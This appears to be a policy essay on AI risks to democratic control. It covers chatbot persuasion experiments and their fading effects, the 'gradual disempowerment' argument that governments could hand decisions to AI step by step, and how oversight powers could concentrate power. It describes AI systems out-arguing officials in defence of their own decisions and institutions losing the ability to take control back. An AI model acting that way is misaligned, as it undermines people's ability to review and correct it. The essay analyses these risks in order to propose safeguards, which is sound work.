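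In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared. Participants were also paid for their attention, whereas few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might keep renewing a small effect.

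Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated, a popular remedy, makes them less persuasive. A stronger rule would forbid public bodies to use chatbots to argue for the government's side in an election or referendum, and would make them publish the instructions given to any chatbot that discusses policy. The results also matter for human review, because an official with five minutes per case is poorly placed to resist a system that can produce dozens of claims in support of its own decision. The system should therefore have to give short reasons that cite documents in the file.

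### Losing control through sensible decisions

People could lose control of their institutions without any AI agent escaping or any official abusing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People can steer both deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. A state also depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

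AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens through a series of individually sensible steps. A ministry might automate its letters, then its routine decisions, then its advice to ministers, because each change saves money and refusing would leave it behind its rivals. As machines produce more of the country's income, the government gets more tax from the machines' owners and less from workers. It then loses little by ignoring workers, who also have less money with which to influence companies and politicians. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

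The early steps in handing decisions to AI systems would be easy to miss. If a government makes 100 kinds of decision and delegates a tenth of the remaining ones to AI each year, people would still make about 35 after ten years and about 12 after 20. By then, people might be richer than ever but unable to change direction. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because it was more profitable to use those resources for machines.

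*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for all assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Progress in 2026 was fast, but replacing nurses, soldiers and electricians also requires machines that can do manual work.

The comparison with oil states is not decisive either. Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its people heavily. Its example suggests that democratic institutions can survive oil wealth if they are strong beforehand.

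Another objection is that AI systems that really did what people wanted would warn them and help them resist. This is a good reason to build trustworthy systems, but they may not be enough. An assistant that faithfully serves a company or ministry will help it compete, and competition drove the delegation in the first place. Citizens would need systems that served their shared interests, and someone would have to fund them.

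Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from losing influence, and call for ways to measure how much they have lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is in use, from managing how it enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

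A government could begin by publishing a register of the decisions it has delegated to AI systems. Each delegation should expire after, say, five years unless the legislature votes to renew it. Agencies should also run each service without AI for a few days every year, so that staff still know how to make these decisions if the government takes them back.

### When oversight concentrates power

Rules that keep people in control of machines also give power to particular people. Licensing officials could abuse their power to help the president's supporters, and a minister who can shut down data centres in an emergency might use that power against a political opponent's data centres. A regulator with access to every unreleased model would know, before almost anyone else, which models could break into a rival's computers.

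The danger grows when machines replace the people who would have to carry out an abuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 200 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that nobody does is:

0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 28,000

If AI agents do most of the work and only ten officials have to cooperate, the chance is about 60%. Neither figure is exact, because real officials influence one another, but a leader who needs fewer people can get away with more.

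Companies could gain the same kind of power. A company that supplied the model behind a country's benefits system, hospitals and army could demand favours by threatening to withdraw it, or quietly decide which arguments its chatbots would make. Companies can also choose who examines their products. According to a British legal briefing on Mondaq, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

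Dividing oversight is better than weakening it, which would leave companies with more of this power. One body should test models, another should decide on restrictions, and a court should be able to overturn those restrictions quickly. Public bodies should also be able to switch between at least two suppliers, even though testing more than one adds to the cost.

AI agents that police or fight for a government should record every instruction they receive in a log that the government can't alter and that inspectors answering to the legislature can read. Using these agents against people inside the country should require approval from outside the executive, because soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and replacing them with machines that follow every order removes that protection.
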